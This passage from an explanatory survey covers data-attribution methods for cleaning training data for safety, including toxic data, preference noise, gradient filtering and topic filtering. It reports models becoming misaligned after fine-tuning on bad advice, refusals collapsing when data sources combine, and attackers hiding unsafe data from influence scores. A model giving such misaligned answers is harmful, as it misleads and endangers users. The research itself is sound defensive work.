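Some harmful data can benefit safety. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing the most toxic 9% of the Pile reduced a model's toxic output by about 18%, but slightly weakened its ability to recognise toxic text.

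Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a larger benefit. They trained models with one billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. Training on 10% toxic data raised the toxicity score from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. They then steered the models by shifting their internal activations away from toxicity as they generated text. With weak steering, the model trained on clean data scored 36.3 and the one trained on 10% toxic data scored 16.3. The two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well, so the improvement came with little loss of general ability.

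Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes the toxicity easier to suppress. The toxic data therefore increase harm if H is measured straight after pretraining, but reduce it if H is measured after steering.

The amount of toxic data matters too. Li and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer some answers to others. After this step, the toxicity score was 38.9 for the model with no toxic data, 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10%, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%.

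Suppose the toxic data in the last model consists of four interchangeable blocks, ignoring small differences in size. Each block has a Shapley value of (29.3 − 38.9)/4, or −2.4 points, so all four appear to reduce toxicity. Removing one block would lower the toxicity score by about 2.5 points, but removing all four would raise it by about 9.5. No ranking of the blocks could show that keeping three is best. Part of the 2.5-point drop could be noise, because Li and colleagues trained each mixture only twice.

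### What averaging over coalitions gets right

Data Shapley captures joint effects that leave-one-out misses. In the threshold game, an analyst who checked only leave-one-out values would find 1,000 zeros and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Philosophers and computer scientists who study blame have made the same point about people. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who all overfish a lake, although 10 would be enough to kill all the fish. Each fisherman can say that the fish would have died anyway. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first assess how far each group could have prevented the outcome, and how difficult that would have been, and then divide the blame with the Shapley value. If coordination was easy and the fishermen are alike, each gets 1/100 of the group's blame. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility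 for the loss, though saving the lake would have required 91 of them to stop.

A document's Shapley value is also the average reduction in harm from removing it, if someone removes all the data one document at a time in random order. The reason is that reversing a random order of arrival gives a random order of departure, and a document's contribution when it arrives equals the reduction in harm when it leaves. This average is relevant to a curator who doesn't yet know what else will be removed. By contrast, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which uses gradients to estimate each example's influence on misalignment, acknowledges that its scores can't be used to detect possible interactions between types of examples.

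Estimating such averages is hard when harm appears only past a threshold. In the game with 1,000 harmful documents, exactly one document gets credit in each random order. After 1,000 orders, about 37% of the documents would still have an estimated value of zero, although all have the same true value.

Choosing better players reduces this problem. Suppose the 1,000 documents come from five websites, one with 800 documents and four with 50 each. The four small sites together have only 200 documents, too few to cause the harm, so it appears exactly when the large site is present. With websites as players, the large site has a value of 1 and the others have zero under Data Shapley, Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out, and removing the large site prevents the harm. If each site had 200 documents instead, any two would be enough to cause the harm. Each site would then have a Shapley value of 1/5, and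 the curator would have to remove four sites.

The utility can also be a better safety score, one that measures harm after the whole training process, includes prompts that resemble suspicious data, and records the worst result instead of the average. This addresses some of the problems with toxic data and hidden misalignment, but evaluators still can't test for triggers they haven't thought of.

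The curator may not need the values if there are few enough players. Five websites form 32 coalitions, and ten form 1,024. A curator who can train and test a small model on each coalition can estimate H for every possible removal, then choose the one that gives up the least while meeting the limit.

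## What happens when attribution scores are used to clean data for safety?

Training and testing a model on every coalition takes a lot of compute, even with only a few data sources. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* avoids most of that training when the data are preferences, which record the better of two answers to a prompt. The players are nine parts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, divided by the source of the prompts. They form 511 non-empty coalitions, but the method trains only nine models.

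It assumes that a developer trains on one source after another. Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ the original model and πᵢ the model trained on source i alone. Under ideal training, the model for a coalition S is then

log π_S(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + Σ [log πᵢ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] + c, with the sum running over the sources i in S,

where c is the same for every answer to that prompt. Each source changes the relative odds of two answers by a fixed amount, whatever came before it. This comes from the training objective and has nothing to do with the linearity axiom.

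To score a coalition, the method takes a fixed set of candidate answers to each prompt and uses the formula to find the one that the coalition's model would rank highest. A reward model then estimates how good that answer is, and the coalition's utility is the average of these estimates.

A curator could replace the reward model with a test for harm. Suppose the original model's log-probability of refusing a dangerous request is 1 unit higher than its log-probability of answering. One source lowers this margin by 0.8 and another by 0.6. With either source alone, the model still refuses, but with both, the margin falls to −0.4 and it answers. Each source has a Shapley value of 1/2, but the curator doesn't need these values. The curator can tell from the reconstructed scores that removing either source is enough to restore the refusal, and can use the reward model to find which one is less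 useful.

The formula is exact only if each source determines the relative odds of every pair of answers to every prompt, which no real dataset does. In tests on four language models, its average errors were at most twice the typical difference between two training runs with different seeds. These tests used ordinary preference data, and the formula might well miss an interaction like the one in the German-answering model.

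For the model Qwen2.5, the sources' values were broadly consistent across three reward models, and most sources derived from the FLAN dataset had values near zero. The experiments did not remove any source or measure harm, so they show that source values are practical to compute but not that using them makes a model safer.

### Finding contradictions in preference data

Preference data contain many mistakes. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of the data used to align language models with human preferences is noisy. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, look for such mistakes without training a model. Their method works as follows:

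1. For each record, find the 15 records with the most similar prompts.
2. Measure how likely a language model considers the record's answer, or its choice between two answers.
3. Show the model one of the 15 neighbours as an example, and measure how much the log-likelihood changes. Repeat for each neighbour.
4. Average the changes to get two scores. A record's incoming score is its neighbours' average effect on it, and its outgoing score is its own average effect on the records that have it as a neighbour.
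5. Compare both scores with those of the record's neighbours, by subtracting the local average and dividing by the local standard deviation.

The players in each small game are the 15 neighbours, and the utility is the log-likelihood of the target record's answer. Step 3 measures only what a neighbour adds to the empty coalition. This score is a semivalue with all its weight on that coalition, so it does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. It still ranked neighbours much as estimated Shapley values did, with an average correlation of 0.66 over 200 targets, and took 1/19 of the computation.

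Step 5 breaks the null player axiom. If a record has no effect on others and its 15 neighbours each have an average effect of +2, its outgoing score is nearly −4. In one audit, Song and colleagues flag records that score below −2, so they would flag this one even though it has no effect on others.

That audit covered 8,433 answers with the top rating in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers. The flagged answers were paired with similar answers that had low ratings, and another language model judged the resulting 70 pairs. It confirmed 18 contradictions, compared with 4 in 70 control pairs. The outgoing score, the one derived from the Shapley value, was useful here.

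It failed on HH-RLHF, a collection of 160,800 pairs of answers. People chose the more helpful or less harmful answer in each pair. The table shows how often the judge found fault with a record's label when comparing the record with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Each group had about 350 records.

| Records | Share at fault |
|---|---|
| Never flagged | 12.0% |
| Random | 19.7% |
| Lowest outgoing scores | 19.2% |
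| Highest outgoing scores | 18.0% |
| Lowest incoming scores | 32.1% |
| Highest incoming scores | 36.6% |

The incoming score works, but it measures how much the other players help to predict the record, not the record's own value as a player. With full Shapley values, the efficiency axiom would make the neighbours' values add up to the effect of showing all 15 neighbours at once. Their average would be that effect divided by 15, which can be measured with two prompts, without game theory.

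Some of the mistakes matter for safety. In one test record, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home. One answer recommends a bus or a taxi, and the other suggests trying to drive first. The human rater preferred the second answer.

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different versions of the data and counted how often it favoured the better answer in each test pair. On a test set with corrected labels, accuracy was 69.2% with the original training data. It rose to 69.7% when they deleted 8,344 pairs with extreme incoming scores, and to 69.8% when they instead repaired the data by reversing or deleting the labels that the judge considered wrong. On the 142 test pairs whose labels the judge had reversed, the model got 98 right with the original data, 103 without the extreme-scoring pairs and 100 with the repaired data. When they continued training from a shared checkpoint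 with five seeds for each version, accuracy on these 142 pairs was 3.6 percentage points higher with the repaired data than with the original.

The improvement seems real but small, and it concerns the ranking of answers, not how often the model gives harmful ones. The same judge chose the training repairs and the test corrections. The experiment didn't include a run with 8,344 randomly chosen pairs removed, which would have been a useful baseline.

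### Gradient scores for unsafe data

Gradient-based attribution estimates whether training on an example pushes the model towards a particular behaviour. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed 97 unsafe conversations from the ToxicChat dataset into about 41,600 ordinary ones. In a second test, they used 65 unsafe conversations from the XSTest-Response dataset. Both training sets also contained over 100 safe responses to unsafe prompts.

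They used a safety classifier and human checks to identify a few unsafe examples. They then scored every training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient for these examples, removed the 100 with the highest scores, and retrained. The table shows the share of unsafe test prompts that got an unsafe answer. Llama Guard and WildGuard are classifiers that use only the text.

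| Training data | Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | Llama-3-8B, XSTest | Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | Gemma-2-9B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 93% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama Guard's top 100 removed | 90% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| WildGuard's top 100 removed | 90% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| Gradient method's top 100 removed | 87% | 5% | 67% | 15% |
| Ordinary conversations only | 67% | 0% | 83% | 70% |

The gradient method has the best result of the three filters in every column, but the tests used only 30 and 20 prompts. For Llama, its lead over WildGuard is one prompt on ToxicChat and two on XSTest. WildGuard was better at identifying the unsafe examples on XSTest, so the gradient method's lead there could mean that it finds the examples that do the most damage, or it could be chance.

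The Gemma results also show why a curator should avoid removing too much data. Gemma was safer after training on the gradient-filtered data than after training only on ordinary conversations, probably because the filtered data still contained many of the safe responses to unsafe prompts.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found that gradient methods often mistake safe refusals for unsafe data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, with and without safe refusals that resembled the unsafe examples. They measured detection on a scale where 1 means every unsafe example ranks above every other example. Adding the refusals barely changed WildGuard's average score, from 0.83 to 0.82. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score of LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37. A curator who relied on LESS could delete the examples that teach a model to refuse.

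No published study appears to have compared Shapley-type scores with gradient attribution or content filters for removing unsafe data from the same training set. *DATE-LM* doesn't include a Shapley method. Its closest method is a plain product of gradients, which resembles one step of In-Run Data Shapley but uses a single set of model parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 0.37 without the refusals and 0.23 with them. Treating these scores as results for In-Run Data Shapley itself would be unfair.

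The dot product of gradients satisfies linearity, but cosine similarity doesn't, because it divides by the gradients' lengths. Jiao and colleagues found that methods based on cosine similarity consistently detected unsafe data better than methods based on the dot product, so dropping linearity seems to have helped here.

### When every example is bad

Classifiers are less useful for finding the most damaging examples when all the data are harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* fine-tuned the model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. The study then removed a fifth of the data using different methods and retrained the model 12 times for each method.

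Removing examples at random made almost no difference to the rate. Removing the examples with the highest gradient-based influence reduced it to about 40%, and removing those with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. When WildGuard chose the examples, removing the most harmful fifth had no significant effect, and removing the least harmful fifth raised the rate only to about 47%.

The ranking therefore contains information about the model's behaviour, but using it to filter the data doesn't make the model safe. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. A developer who knew what the data contained should discard the entire dataset.

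The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores. A developer can't assume that a list of dangerous examples compiled with a small model will be accurate for a larger one.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used datasets that were half harmless and half misaligned. They measured each example's influence on an internal direction associated with a trait such as "evil", rather than on particular answers. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting tested. A much simpler method, which only checks how strongly an example activates that direction, often did about as well as standard influence functions.

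### Filtering whole topics before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's training text by topic, rather than by the value of individual examples, to keep the model from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. A word list flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms. In one version of the filter, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of the training data.

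"Deep Ignorance" compares models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. On the harder version of a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing, with no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant biology papers, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training could withstand.

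In cooperative game terms, this experiment treats the entire topic as one player, so the filter doesn't have to value individual documents. The experiment measures the topic's leave-one-out value, which is the change in harm when the topic is actually removed.

The filter removes useful data. The word list alone removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In the last stage it would have removed 9.4%, but the classifier cleared nearly half of those. O'Brien and colleagues accepted such over-filtering to avoid missing dangerous documents, but acknowledge it could have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

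Filtering is also not a complete defence. The models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than against general tendencies such as toxicity. This would explain why their results differ from the finding that some toxic text can make a model easier to correct, but it is still a hypothesis because the studies differ in many other ways.

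### Choosing between the methods

Computing Data Shapley by retraining takes too much compute for datasets of this size. Song and colleagues estimate that 100 training runs on HH-RLHF would take 2,600 GPU-hours, which they call a lower bound for Data Shapley. That bound is very loose, because a single random order of the 160,800 records would need a new run each time a record is added, or about two million GPU-hours if a run's time is proportional to the amount of data. Their own method took under 10 GPU-hours, plus 8,500 calls to the judge.

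Simpler scores can work just as well. A record's training loss partway through an ordinary run identified contradictions slightly better than the incoming score and took a similar amount of computation, although it isn't available before training. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions and 57 seconds with their simplest method. *GradShield* (2026) filters harmful fine-tuning data using only first-order gradients, which also avoids the most computationally intensive part of influence functions. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

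The methods also differ in what a curator must know in advance:

- Gradient methods need examples of the harm, or a model that already shows it. The bad-advice study took its target answers from the misaligned model itself.
- Topic filters need a definition of the forbidden subject and labelled documents, but nobody has to produce a dangerous model first.
- In-context scores need neither, because they look for disagreement between similar records. They could therefore miss a group of records that all teach the same harmful behaviour.

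Gradient methods are more flexible than classifiers because they can be used when no suitable classifier exists. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to a dataset for predicting people's occupations. Filtering with a gradient method reduced the resulting gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma, but only from 0.16 to 0.14 for Llama. They also warn that an attacker could manipulate influence scores to hide unsafe data.

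Rare data need protection under any of these methods. Song and colleagues exempt a record from deletion if few other records have it as a neighbour, because a lack of similar examples can look like a contradiction. This exemption has no basis in the Shapley axioms, which set no requirement for how varied the remaining data should be.

Contributors may want to know why a developer removed their data. A topic filter can point to the words that triggered a review, though the classifier's final score may be harder to explain. A gradient score indicates only that an example would push a particular model in a bad direction, and the result might differ for the next model. Song and colleagues offer the most concrete explanation, because they show each suspicious record beside a similar one with a conflicting label. But when they had three language models judge 448 such pairs from the test set, all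 three agreed on only 48%, so a contributor could reasonably ask for a person to decide.
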